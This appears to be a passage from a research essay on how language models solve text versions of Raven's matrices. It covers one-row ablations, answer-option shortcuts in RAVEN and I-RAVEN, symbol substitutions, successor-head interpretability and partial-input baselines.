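Bazigaran and Sohn found a different mismatch when they gave OpenAI's o1-mini 255 sets of example numbers. With a single example, people extended the concept to nearby numbers or to multiples, as the Bayesian model predicts, while o1-mini mostly accepted only the number it had been shown. With four examples, o1-mini was about as close to the Bayesian model as people were. Of the model variants they tried, one with no prior fitted o1-mini best, which is some evidence against the idea that language models have rich priors about numbers. However, judging whether a number belongs to a concept is a different task from predicting what comes next in a row, and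 the 2023 experiment used different models.

### What the relations should show, and what Hu and colleagues found

If models beat chance by combining the incomplete row with sensible expectations, their success should depend heavily on the relation. Constant should be easiest. The toy solver gives the right value an average probability of 95% under Constant and 68% under Progression. Accuracy on Distribute Three should be close to chance, since most of the values it needs are in the deleted rows.

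Hu and colleagues expected a pattern like this too, reasoning that two items are enough to show a constant color or an increasing size. They were surprised to find only marginal differences in the one-row condition, both with naming alone and with full decomposition. Number, the attribute that models captured best, was the only exception.

Part of the explanation may be that they grouped puzzles by the relations and attributes each one requires, and most puzzles require several. A solver can therefore fail a puzzle with a Constant attribute by getting another attribute wrong. In the toy example with two-value options, the gap between Constant and Distribute Three is 38 points for single attributes. It shrinks to 23 points when comparing whole three-attribute puzzles that have at least one Constant attribute with those that have at least one Distribute Three attribute. The gap would probably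 shrink further for puzzles with more rules.

But 23 points is more than marginal. Either the real puzzles make the relations much harder to tell apart than the toy does, or the models weren't using the row as an ideal solver would. For example, the options could have favored the right answer regardless of the relation. Scoring each attribute separately in the one-row condition would show which explanation is right. For now, the results by relation are the best evidence against the view that the incomplete row and a good prior explain everything.

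It is also unclear why number is an exception. GPT-3's high one-row scores on grids can't be the whole reason, because position rules are limited to the same layouts and didn't stand out. Number may stand out because the text gives it twice, once directly and once through the filled places in the occupancy map, or because options with different numbers of figures differ in length, which affects the score.

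The relations are more informative once the complete rows are back. Hersche and colleagues had GPT-4 write out the missing values in Center puzzles with all three rows present:

| Relation | Toy solver, one row | GPT-4, three rows, attributes together | GPT-4, three rows, attributes separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Progression | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Distribute Three | 14% | 91.6% | 99.5% |
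| Arithmetic | 51% | 27.1% | 73.6% |

GPT-4 didn't need the complete rows to get a perfect score on Constant, so we can't tell from that score whether it used them. Distribute Three is much better evidence, because even an ideal solver would rarely name the right value from the last row alone. GPT-4 must have used the earlier rows there, so Distribute Three is the first place to look for a RAVEN score that measures learning from examples.

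Arithmetic is the exception. With all attributes in one prompt, GPT-4 did worse with three rows than the toy solver does with one, though the real values have a different distribution. Hersche and colleagues suspected that the model was sometimes ignoring the complete rows, so they looked for simpler rules that would produce its wrong answers, such as repeating the last value, continuing the last step, or reusing a value from the second row. Such rules could explain 32 of GPT-4's 68 errors and 57 of Llama-3's 142. That would mean models can use only part of the puzzle even when they have all of it. However, the attributes take at most ten values and the list of simpler rules is fairly broad, so some of the matches are probably coincidences. A comparison with randomly chosen wrong answers would help estimate how many.

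## What changes when the answer options change

RAVEN's generator made each wrong option by copying the right answer and changing one attribute at random. According to Camposampiero and colleagues, this step created RAVEN's shortcut, which is to pick the option with the most common attributes. The left column below shows a set of options made this way for the invented Center puzzle from earlier, whose answer is (6, 0.6, 40).

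| RAVEN-style options | I-RAVEN-style options |
|---|---|
| (6, 0.6, 40), right | (6, 0.6, 40), right |
| (3, 0.6, 40) | (4, 0.6, 40) |
| (4, 0.6, 40) | (6, 0.3, 40) |
| (5, 0.6, 40) | (4, 0.3, 40) |
| (6, 0.3, 40) | (6, 0.6, 20) |
| (6, 0.5, 40) | (4, 0.6, 20) |
| (6, 0.6, 20) | (6, 0.3, 20) |
| (6, 0.6, 30) | (4, 0.3, 20) |

On the left, five of the eight options have type 6, six have size 0.6 and six have color 40. Only the correct answer combines all three, and the context-blind model learned to exploit this pattern.

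The right column follows I-RAVEN, short for Impartial-RAVEN, which a separate team led by Sheng Hu published in 2021. One can build such a set by starting with the right answer and adding a copy with a different type. Copying both with a different size makes four options, and copying all four with a different color makes eight. Every value appears in exactly four of the eight options, so counting values doesn't help identify the answer.

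The language models in the 2023 experiments couldn't count values in either dataset, but the new options changed their scores a great deal anyway.

### The same average from different scores

Hu and colleagues reran their tests on I-RAVEN and found "similar performance trends". The one-row results appear only in a chart of averages over the seven layouts. For the whole puzzle, the results are available layout by layout. These are the accuracies with all three rows and naming alone:

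| Layout | Smallest OPT, RAVEN | Smallest OPT, I-RAVEN | GPT-3, RAVEN | GPT-3, I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x3Grid | 60.6% | 20.8% | 86.4% | 56.6% |
| 2x2Grid | 42.0% | 17.2% | 78.0% | 56.4% |
| O-IG | 19.4% | 20.2% | 74.8% | 71.4% |
| Center | 22.2% | 37.6% | 77.2% | 80.8% |
| O-IC | 12.2% | 26.2% | 64.8% | 81.8% |
| U-D | 9.8% | 23.0% | 53.6% | 67.6% |
| L-R | 7.6% | 24.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% |
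| Mean | 24.8% | 24.2% | 69.9% | 68.6% |

The smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, lost 40 points on 3x3Grid and gained 17 on L-R, and its mean moved by less than one point. The two OPT models in between, with 1.3 and 13 billion parameters, show the same pattern. For all four models, both grid layouts fell by more than 20 points, the four layouts without grids rose, and O-IG, which has one part of each kind, hardly moved. The changes happen to cancel. (A few of the small ones, such as GPT-3's gain on Center, could be noise.)

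The trends are "similar" in that larger models still did better and the averages barely changed. But the order of the layouts reversed. The two grid layouts were GPT-3's best on RAVEN and its worst on I-RAVEN.

This matters for the one-row result because the grid layouts accounted for two thirds of GPT-3's margin over chance. GPT-3 scored 73.0% on RAVEN's 3x3Grid puzzles when given a single incomplete row, but only 56.6% on I-RAVEN's when given the entire puzzle. Complete rows helped on every RAVEN layout, so deleting them is unlikely to raise the I-RAVEN score. If it doesn't, at least 16 of the 73 percentage points depended on RAVEN's answer options.

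The reversal also weakens one of Hersche and colleagues' reasons for testing only Center. They cite GPT-3's lower scores on Center than on the grids, but those scores come from RAVEN. Their own tests used I-RAVEN, where GPT-3 scored 24 points higher on Center than on either grid. I-RAVEN-X kept the restriction to Center.

### Why the simple layouts got easier

RAVEN's answer sets make the task easier for anyone who can compare the options, but harder for a model that scores each option on its own.

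Suppose a model gives some numbers a higher probability than others for reasons unrelated to the puzzle, and the score of an option is the sum of the scores of its attributes. That is how the scoring works with decomposition, and it's a rough approximation with naming alone. In the left-hand set above, the right answer beats (3, 0.6, 40) only if 6 scores higher than 3. To beat all seven wrong options, 6 has to outscore three other numbers, 0.6 has to outscore two, and 40 has to outscore two. If the preferences are random, the probability of all that is:

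1/4 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/36, or 2.8%

In the right-hand set, each of the three values has only one rival, so the probability is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 12.5%.

A puzzle with two single figures, as in L-R, has six attributes. If RAVEN spreads its seven changes over them as evenly as possible, one correct value has two alternatives and the other five have one each, which gives 1/96, or about 1%. However the changes are distributed, the result is never above 12.5%.

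This could explain why the smallest OPT model scored below chance on L-R. It also strengthens the earlier suspicion that 12.5% is too high a baseline for GPT-3's one-row scores on L-R and U-D.

Competent models face a milder form of the same problem. If the comparisons were independent, a model that picks the right value in 90% of them would get all seven of RAVEN's right about 48% of the time and all three of I-RAVEN's about 73% of the time. They aren't independent, because several can involve the same right value, and the calculation fits the actual scores only loosely. GPT-3's 65.6% on I-RAVEN's L-R puzzles would imply 37% on RAVEN's, but it scored 54.2%. Scores are still lower on RAVEN than on I-RAVEN, as the calculation predicts, for all four layouts without grids and for all four models.

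### Why the grids got harder

The grids became much harder, although by the same reasoning they should have become easier too. Something in RAVEN's grid options must therefore have favored the right answer strongly enough to outweigh the extra comparisons. It was probably something simple, since even the smallest model did so well on RAVEN's 3x3Grid.

Description length is one possible explanation. Hu and colleagues described a grid by listing each distinct value of an attribute once, so a grid with three sizes of figure gets a longer description than a grid with one. If the right answer has several sizes and a wrong option is made by giving every figure the same new size, the wrong option's description is shorter. Length affects the score, so a model could pick right answers that were systematically longer or shorter without reasoning about the rows.

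Another possibility is that RAVEN's wrong options rarely differed from the right answer in position, the hardest attribute. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-3 did poorly on position until they gave each attribute its own prompt. If I-RAVEN's options differ in position more often than RAVEN's do, this weakness would lower GPT-3's score more on I-RAVEN. The scores with full decomposition fit this explanation fairly well. GPT-3's drop shrinks from 30 points to 11 on 3x3Grid and from 22 points to 5 on 2x2Grid.

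If length is responsible, part of the RAVEN score has nothing to do with the puzzle. If position is responsible, the models did solve the puzzles they were given, but those puzzles were easier than they look from the grid. Counting the tokens in each option and recording which attribute each wrong option changes would test both explanations without running a model.

### What one option can reveal

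Scoring each option separately prevents a model from comparing them, but the scores can still be biased. The model can give higher scores to common numbers, numbers that repeat something already in the text, or descriptions of a certain length.

The toy puzzle from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much such preferences help. Here the options are I-RAVEN-style, with one random wrong value per attribute, and the solver guesses whenever it has no preference between the right and wrong values. These are again original calculations, not experimental results.

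| What the solver goes by | All three attributes right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5% |
| How often each value is the third in a row | 14% |
| Repeating the last visible value | 20% |
| Continuing the last visible step | 43% |
| All four relations, weighed by Bayes' rule | 70% |

The second line shows the best score possible from the options alone in this puzzle, which is barely above guessing because the middle values are only slightly more common than the others. Above-chance scores on I-RAVEN are therefore better evidence that models use the incomplete row than the same scores on RAVEN would be. However, real grid descriptions differ in length, which this toy puzzle doesn't capture.

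A solver that favors repeated values reaches 20% because doing so rarely misleads it. When an attribute is constant, the right value always repeats the last one and the wrong value never does. When an attribute follows another relation, favoring repetition misleads the solver only if the wrong value matches the last visible one, which happens one time in eight. So a model could beat chance on a perfectly balanced answer set just by expecting the last number to repeat.

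Expecting the last step to continue is more specific, and Hu and colleagues seem to mean this by a useful prior. Repetition alone would not easily explain a score near 43% on balanced options.

A standard correction for scoring options this way, described earlier, is to subtract the option's log-probability without the question. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) also lists dividing the log-probability by the option's length in characters, which removes the advantage of short options.

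The choice of score for the answer options can change the result, as *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) found. It describes five scores, two of which correct for how likely an option was to begin with. Hu and colleagues used one score throughout. The token-based correction in *Lessons from the Trenches* divides an option's log-probability by its length in tokens, which would keep length from having a different effect when the rows are removed.

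### The missing zero-row condition

The 2023 experiment needed another condition with no rows. The model would get only a neutral opening, such as "row 3: (", and score the same eight options by the same rule. This would take little compute and would also provide the quantity used in the subtraction described above.

For GPT-3's one-row score of 36.8% on Center, the possible results would mean quite different things:

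| Accuracy with no rows | What it would mean for the 36.8% |
|---|---|
| About 37% | The incomplete row adds little, and the options account for the score |
| About 12.5% | The options alone don't help, so the model must be using the row |
| About 3% | The options work against the model, and the row is worth more than the 24-point margin over chance suggests |

A result of, say, 25% would suggest that both contribute. As with the other conditions, the comparison should be made puzzle by puzzle. Accuracy only records whether the right option scores highest. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* describes a more sensitive measure, which converts the eight scores into probabilities that add up to one and records the right option's probability. This would detect a preference for the right option even when another option scores higher.

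Removing the last row changes the prompt's format and length, just as removing the complete rows does. A second control would avoid this by replacing the last row with an incomplete row from a different puzzle, so that the model still sees the usual brackets and plausible numbers but nothing about this answer. If accuracy stayed at 36.8%, the original row's values couldn't explain it.

Neither control would show how the model uses the row. If accuracy is at chance with no rows and above chance with one, the model may have a sensible expectation about number patterns, or it may just be repeating values. Looking at puzzles in which no attribute is constant could separate these explanations.

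Researchers could still run both controls on the OPT models, which showed the largest drops on the grids.

### Hiding the options

A more drastic change is to remove the options and have the model write the answer. Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*, did this with RAVEN puzzles that have a single figure per item, described in words. They tested OpenAI's leading models at the time, both with the options hidden and with all eight listed in the prompt. The last column is calculated from their figures, on the assumption that a model picks correctly whenever it could have written the answer and otherwise guesses at random.

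| Model | Options hidden | Options listed | Expected if it otherwise guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 41.0% | 69.7% | 48.4% |
| text-davinci-003 | 34.3% | 46.1% | 42.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.6% | 27.6% | 32.3% |

GPT-4 gained 29 points from seeing the options, and guessing accounts for only seven. Some of the rest is probably legitimate, since a model that has worked out the size and color can rule out options with the wrong ones. But GPT-4 saw all of RAVEN's original options at once, so it could also have picked the one with the most common attributes, and the two scores can't show how much of the gain came from each method.

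The same problem affects a more impressive result from Gendron and colleagues, who trained a version of Meta's LLaMA2 on these multiple-choice puzzles and raised its accuracy from 13.5% to 97.7%. The context-blind model also scored nearly perfectly, without seeing the grid. On layouts that weren't in its training, the LLaMA2 model's accuracy fell to about 55%. Choosing the answer with the most common attributes works on every layout, so the model probably hadn't learned that trick in a general form, but it doesn't seem to have learned a general way of solving the puzzles either.

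On I-RAVEN, listing the options lowered scores instead. Besides GPT-4's drop on Center, mentioned earlier, Hersche and colleagues found that Llama-3 70B fell from 79.0% to 22.8%. I-RAVEN's options are balanced so that no value is the most common, which may explain part of the contrast. The scoring explains another part, because a program matched each written answer to the nearest option, so a partly wrong answer could still earn the point. The 79.0% is therefore a more lenient open-ended score than the ones in the table. Llama-3 was also a base model, not trained to follow instructions, and may have been bad at choosing from a numbered list.

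Results from newer models don't show which format is easier. Haznitrama and colleagues tested models on the same 200 text matrices with and without answer options. Without the options, GPT-5's score rose from 54.0% to 60.5%, a difference that could be noise, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 56.0% to 38.5% and Grok 4 Fast's from 69.0% to 55.5%. In the open-ended version, a program accepts any string that satisfies the rules, not just one exact answer.

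As in RAVEN, Haznitrama and colleagues made the wrong options by editing the right one, for example by swapping two characters or adding one. This could bring back RAVEN's flaw. If each wrong string is one edit away from the right answer, two wrong strings will often be two edits apart, so a model could find the right answer by picking the string most similar to all the others. Turning off step-by-step reasoning, which was possible in four models, clearly raised multiple-choice accuracy but had no consistent effect on open-ended answers. That result would fit such a shortcut, but Haznitrama and colleagues think that the wrong options confuse long chains of reasoning, which is just as plausible. Giving the models the eight strings without the matrix would help to decide between the two explanations.

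## What changes when the symbols change, and what is found inside the models

A reader who knows that 5 comes after 4 can make a good guess at how "3, 4" continues, but not at how "harbor, moss" does, because those words have no familiar order. So if text-only models solve incomplete puzzles using what they learned about numbers from text, they should do worse when the numbers are replaced with symbols that have no order.

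### Numbers, words and character pictures

Hu and colleagues tried two alternatives to numbers for writing Center puzzles. One replaced each attribute value with a random word from a large collection of text. The other turned each figure into a small picture made of keyboard characters. Their arrangement gave the shape, the picture's height and width gave the size, and the choice of character gave the shading.

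| How the figures were written | Best accuracy on Center |
|---|---|
| Numbers in order | 77.2% |
| Random words | 51.8% |
| Character pictures | 28.2% |

The models had all three rows in this comparison, so it is only indirect evidence about the one-row result. It shows how much familiar, ordered symbols help a model that also has examples. The advantage of numbers over words grew with model size, to more than 20 points in the larger models. Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models make better use of the relations between numbers.

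Random words still show which entries are the same. A solver that can tell only this will find Constant easy, and it can solve Distribute Three by finding the word missing from the last row. It can sometimes solve Progression too, because the rows overlap. If one row reads "moss, harbor, ticket" and the last row starts with "lamp, moss", the next word is "harbor".

In the toy puzzle from the earlier sections, which has nine values per attribute, this kind of overlap is enough to solve about half of all Progression rows. A solver that uses it and guesses on everything else would get about 40% of Center puzzles right with RAVEN-style options, or 48% if shape never follows Arithmetic, as in RAVEN. This is another original calculation, not a published result. The best score with random words was 51.8%, so a model could get close to that score just by matching words.

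The 25-point gap between numbers and words may have causes other than the missing order. A random word can take several tokens where a number takes one, and uneven lengths affect the score. Rows of unrelated words are also unlike most text, which could make their patterns harder to detect.

The character pictures are the closest of the three to what a person sees. The score of 28.2% is well above chance, but it suggests that text pretraining helps with visual puzzles mainly after someone has translated them into numbers.

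### Patterns in arbitrary tokens

Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, tested more directly whether models can handle patterns in meaningless symbols. A simple invented prompt in their format reads:

```
2 7 4, 7 2; 6 1 8, 1 6; 3 9 5, 9 3; 8 4 0,
```

The answer is "4 8", because each output swaps the first two digits and drops the third. The rule doesn't depend on the digits being numbers, so it still holds if an arbitrary token replaces each digit. In one random alphabet, for instance, 8 becomes "falls" and 9 becomes "Chev".

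They used this method on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles where colored grids change according to a hidden rule. The prompts listed each grid row by row, with a digit for each color, and gave an average of 3.3 worked examples per puzzle. With digits, text-davinci-003, a slightly later GPT-3 version than the one in the one-row experiment, solved 85 of 800 puzzles. With random tokens, it solved an average of 44 across five random alphabets.

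Some ARC puzzles may have been in the training data, which would help a model more with the original digits than with random tokens. Mirchandani and colleagues therefore also generated new puzzles from simple operations such as reversing, shifting, swapping and repeating. On these, accuracy was 75% with the usual symbols and 58% with random ones.

The order of the symbols hardly matters in either set of puzzles. ARC's digits are only labels for colors, and one can reverse a list of words as easily as a list of numbers. Yet random tokens lowered the model's score by 17 points on the new puzzles. Part of Hu and colleagues' 25-point gap could likewise come from the strangeness of the text.

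A model that solves puzzles written in random tokens must be learning the pattern from the prompt, since it can't have learned beforehand what the tokens stand for. This is good evidence of a general ability to find patterns, but that ability needs examples. The one-row condition has none, so a model has to rely much more on what it learned about the symbols in training.

In another of their experiments, several models could continue a wave written as whole numbers from 0 to 100, including one whose swings kept getting larger. To continue that one, a model has to produce numbers that haven't appeared yet, so it needs to use the order of numbers. Similarly, the most likely value after "3, 4" isn't in the prompt. If the values were arbitrary words, the prompt would give no hint about which new word to choose.

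How the text breaks into tokens also affects results, so an encoding can hide an ability as well as make a model appear to have one it lacks. If a grid is written as "8686" without spaces, some models read "86" as a single token, which obscures the pattern of single digits. According to Mirchandani and colleagues, this explains why many models had seemed almost incapable of solving ARC puzzles.

### The dispute over digit matrices

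Raven's puzzles are old, and descriptions of their rules are easy to find. To rule out memorized answers, Webb, Holyoak and Lu wrote a new text version, the Digit Matrices, for *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). Each cell of a three-by-three matrix contains one or more digits in brackets. In some problems, up to three rules (Constant, Distribute Three and Progression) apply at once, each to a different digit position. Other problems use logic, for example by putting into one cell every digit that appears in either of two other cells.

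Webb and colleagues gave the problems to the GPT-3 model text-davinci-003, without instructions or solved examples, and to 40 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 did better than the students' average, though some students beat it and one got everything right. GPT-3's odds of being right were 1.88 times the students' odds when both had to write the answer, and 6.27 times when both chose from a list. For someone with 60% accuracy, or odds of 1.5 to 1, multiplying the odds by 1.88 would raise accuracy to 74%, and multiplying them by 6.27 would raise it to 90%.

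These are strong results for complete puzzles that the model can't have seen. Among problems with two rules, those with a Progression rule were harder, especially for GPT-3. The rule multiplied the students' odds of success by 0.41 and GPT-3's by 0.07. If both started at 90% accuracy, the students would fall to 79% and GPT-3 to 39%.

Webb and colleagues interpret the shared difficulty as a sign of human-like reasoning, because people generally find relations between items harder than features of single items. The difference in size suggests another explanation. Under Constant and Distribute Three, the solver can always copy the answer digit from elsewhere in the matrix, but under Progression the answer may be a new digit. A model that is better at copying than at counting would show this pattern, although GPT-4's near-perfect scores on Progression in RAVEN suggest that the weakness was gone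 by then.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with two changes. In one version, they replaced the digits with other symbols, which made little difference to how well people or three GPT models performed. Symbols without an agreed order can't show a steady increase, so this result mainly concerns rules about sameness and position. It also suggests that unfamiliar symbols alone don't always lower performance much, although Mirchandani and colleagues found a drop with random tokens.

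The other version moved the empty cell from the bottom right to a random place. People's accuracy stayed the same, while the GPT models' accuracy fell sharply. The rules hadn't changed, so a solver that had worked them out should still have been able to fill the cell. A language model can fill a cell at the bottom right by continuing the text, because the text ends there, but it can't do this when the empty cell is elsewhere.

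This matters for the 2023 experiments because the missing item in RAVEN is always last. Hu and colleagues' scoring rule would make it easy to try other positions, since it needs only the probability of the whole text with an option in place. It would also avoid having to ask the model about a gap in the middle. A model may not understand such an unusual question, which is another possible reason the GPT models failed.

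The two groups had already argued about letter puzzles such as "If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become?" When the prompt supplied a shuffled alphabet, people still did fairly well on simple problems, but GPT models got much worse. In their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) attribute the failures to counting, because a solver has to find letters' positions in the new alphabet. GPT-4 did about as well as people once it could write and run code to look up each letter's position.

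The reply is reasonable, but the two versions of GPT-4 in the comparison differed in more than the ability to count. Plain GPT-4 was told to answer without explanation, while the version with code usually reasoned step by step. Lewis and Mitchell also found that the models could generally name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet when asked directly. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey of the field, treats the failures as a broader problem with abstraction. The reply doesn't address the results with moved gaps because it came out before them.

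The two sides mostly agree on the question of a prior. A model does better when it learned the required order in training than when the prompt has to supply a new one.

### Predicting images after training on text

Text often contains numbers and letters but seldom raw image data. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested whether expectations learned from text help predict images.

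Their method relies on a link between prediction and file size. A good compression scheme gives short codes to likely symbols and long codes to unlikely ones. The ideal length is:

code length in bits = −log₂(probability of the symbol)

A symbol with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Better predictions of the next symbol make the compressed file smaller, so the file size measures how well the model predicts.

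The test data were 32-by-64-pixel grayscale patches of photographs, each written as 2,048 bytes. The main model was Chinchilla, which DeepMind had trained on websites, books and code.

| Compressor | Size of the images after compression |
|---|---|
| PNG, a standard image format | 58.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 53.4% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 48.0% |
| Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia | 185% to 216% |

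(The paper's abstract gives 43.4% for Chinchilla, where its table of results has 48.0%. Both figures are better than PNG's. They leave out the size of the model itself, which is far larger than the images, so this isn't a practical way to store photographs.)

Chinchilla compressed the images to 48% of their original size, or about 3.8 bits per pixel instead of 8. This is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 14 equally likely shades instead of 256. Chinchilla saved no space on random data, as expected.

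Training on text can therefore leave a model with expectations that work on images. But the small Wikipedia models predicted the images so badly that the files roughly doubled in size. These models had at most 3.2 million parameters and far less training data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of scale from that of the variety of text.

The result is less surprising given that neighboring pixels in photographs usually have similar shades, so expecting values to repeat or change gradually is already very useful. Delétang and colleagues also found that predictions improve as the model sees more of a patch, and they attribute the good compression to this in-context learning. One row of a RAVEN puzzle offers only a few numbers to learn from, so although the experiment makes a general prior more plausible, it can't show that such a prior is strong enough to work after two items.

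### How a model could continue "3, 4"

Researchers have also looked for the parts of a model that continue sequences. A transformer processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block called an MLP, which processes each token's information separately.

Some attention heads copy earlier tokens. A well-known type, the induction head, looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever came after it. After "5, 5", it can predict another 5, because the first 5 had a 5 after it, but after "3, 4" it can't make a prediction this way, because the 4 hasn't occurred before.

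With all three rows present, copying becomes much more powerful. In the invented Center puzzle, the shapes are 4, 6, 5 in the first row and 6, 5, 4 in the second, and the third row starts with 5, 4. The first row has a 6 after the 4, so copying gives 6, the correct answer. It works every time if no value occurs twice in the same row or column, because the three rows then go through the same cycle from different starting points. GPT-4's high accuracy on Distribute Three does show that it used the earlier rows, but it may have used them only to look up what came next. (In a real prompt, commas and other attributes separate the values, so a head would need to match more than the last token.)

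To continue "3, 4" with a 5, a model needs a mechanism for counting. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found attention heads that do this. After the model's initial processing, they ran tokens such as "4", "Monday" and "first" through a single head and checked which token of the same kind the output favored most. They called a head a successor head if it favored the next item for more than half of the tokens. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

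The heads use an internal code for position in a sequence, and different kinds of tokens share this code. In the model that Gould and colleagues studied most closely, "2", "32", "February" and "second" had one component of it in common. The researchers could also separate a token's number from its type, such as numeral or month. In an informal test, they combined the number part of "triangle" with the part that marks a numeral, and got 3. The same procedure turned "week" into 7. So when Hu and colleagues wrote "3" in place of a triangle, they made explicit an association that a text-trained model may already have.

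Gould and colleagues also found that successor heads favor numbers that are too large over numbers that are too small. If this bias affects the one-row scores, rows that rise should be easier than rows that fall. The published results don't separate the two directions, but a rerun on the public OPT models could.

A successor head alone isn't enough to continue a sequence, because the model first has to recognize that there is one. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, traced the process through GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads. They used sentences containing rising numbers, number words or months, and disabled one part at a time. Their measure was how strongly the model preferred the correct next item to the last item shown. Applied to "3, 4", their account goes like this:

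| Part of the model | What it appears to do | Loss on numerals when disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, head 5 | Connects the 3 and the 4 as tokens of the same kind | 28% |
| Layer 4, head 4 | Registers that the 4 follows the 3 in order | 33% |
| Layer 7, head 11 | Carries this information to the end of the text | 42% |
| Layer 9, head 1 | Focuses on the 4 and favors the 5 | 35% |
| Layer 9, MLP | Makes 5 the leading prediction | over 90% |

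The head in layer 4 responded to months in the right order but not to numbers in a random order. In most cases, the correct answer became the model's leading prediction only after the MLP in layer 9. Lan and colleagues therefore think that the MLP finds the next item and that the successor head mostly reinforces it.

Lan and colleagues found similar heads in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They disabled the sets of heads that it uses for counting sequences and recorded how often it then failed on related tasks:

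| Task | Failures without the sequence heads | Failures without random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of 1 | 96% to 100% | 3% |
| Steps of 2 | 96% to 100% | 8% |
| Two-digit addition | 98% to 100% | 33% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 92% to 96% | 20% |

These tasks closely resemble RAVEN's Progression and Arithmetic relations. A model that has learned to count and add from ordinary text already has much of what those two relations require. But the test sentences for GPT-2 showed three items before the gap, whereas an incomplete RAVEN row has only two and often several plausible continuations. Lan and colleagues also kept only sentences that the model could already complete.

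### Similar accuracy from different parts

Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the GPT-3 version behind the one-row scores, but we could learn more about it from other models if all language models continued sequences in the same way. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared three public models that use about a billion parameters at a time, testing them on 118 sequences of days, months, ordinal words and numbers. In each model, Xu disabled the five heads whose attention pattern looked most like a successor head's, and compared the damage with that from disabling random heads in the same layers.

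| Model | Correct next item | Points lost without the five heads | Average points lost without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 78.8% | 38 | 21 |
| OLMo 1B | 80.5% | 81 | 58 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 76.3% | 2 | 21 |

With 118 sequences, each accuracy has a standard error of nearly four points, so the models are about equally accurate, but they depend on different parts. Disabling the heads that attend to the previous token lowered OLMoE's accuracy by 58 points and Pythia's by 28. OLMo's accuracy fell by 81 points, but the five heads disabled were all in its first layer, where disabling almost anything does a lot of damage, so the drop is weak evidence that those heads do the counting.

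Xu chose heads by where they attend, whereas Gould and colleagues tested the heads' outputs. OLMoE could therefore have successor heads that Xu's method missed. Even so, similar scores don't guarantee similar mechanisms. The circuit in GPT-2 shows one way a text-trained model can continue "3, 4", and GPT-3 and the OPT models may have used another.

### A general prior or knowledge of the puzzle

A useful prior could be a general expectation that values repeat or move in even steps, which would help with house numbers, dates and numbered lists as much as with RAVEN. Or it could be knowledge specific to RAVEN, such as that steps are never larger than 2, that the third number is often the sum of the first two, or that the same three values return in every row.

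The evidence supports the view that the models rely on general expectations. Models of many sizes have parts that copy and parts that count, both of which are useful for ordinary text. Chinchilla's expectations also carried over to photographs, which have none of RAVEN's rules. All of these results can be explained without assuming that the models knew anything specific about Raven's matrices. The results give no evidence of such knowledge, though they don't rule it out.

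It is less certain that the general prior produced the one-row scores. Nobody in these studies looked inside a model while it processed an incomplete RAVEN row. Scores in the one-row condition were also nearly equal across relations, which is evidence that copying and counting are not the full explanation. Similar models contain parts that could produce such scores, so the explanation is credible but unconfirmed.

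Changing the symbols in the one-row condition would be a much better test. Hu and colleagues report results with word names only for complete puzzles. One could give the OPT models a single incomplete row written with the usual numbers, with random words, or with shuffled numbers, where every 4 becomes a 7, every 5 becomes a 2, and so on. Shuffled numbers are as familiar as the originals and still show when a value repeats, but they no longer rise in even steps.

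In the toy puzzle with balanced options, repeating the last value solves 20% of the puzzles and continuing the last step solves 43%. A model that continues the step should lose much of its accuracy when the numbers are shuffled, while a model that only repeats the last value should lose almost none. If accuracy stayed well above 20% even with random words, neither strategy would be enough to explain it, and the answer options should be checked next.

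## Answering multiple-choice questions without the question

Researchers were removing parts of text benchmarks years before Hu and colleagues deleted RAVEN's complete rows, and they have argued a good deal about what the results mean. A drop to chance accuracy doesn't prove that a benchmark is sound, and models aren't necessarily cheating if they still score above chance.

### Judging a sentence without its context

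The practice became common in work on natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The first large English dataset for this task, SNLI, has 570,000 pairs. Its premises come from image captions, and crowdworkers wrote a hypothesis to fit each label.

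In 2018, several groups trained models on hypotheses alone and got good results, even though nobody can judge "The boy is crying" without knowing anything about the boy. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) cites one such model, which beat the strategy of always choosing the most common label by 35 percentage points. The workers' writing habits had made the labels predictable. For example, someone who has to write a false sentence about a man playing a guitar may well write "Nobody is playing", so a model can learn that "nobody" usually means contradiction.

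Other tasks have similar problems. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) lists fact-checking, where models can often judge a claim without the evidence, and questions meant to require several facts, which often need only one.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the standard procedure. A researcher chooses which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test example down to that part, then trains and tests a new model on the reduced examples.

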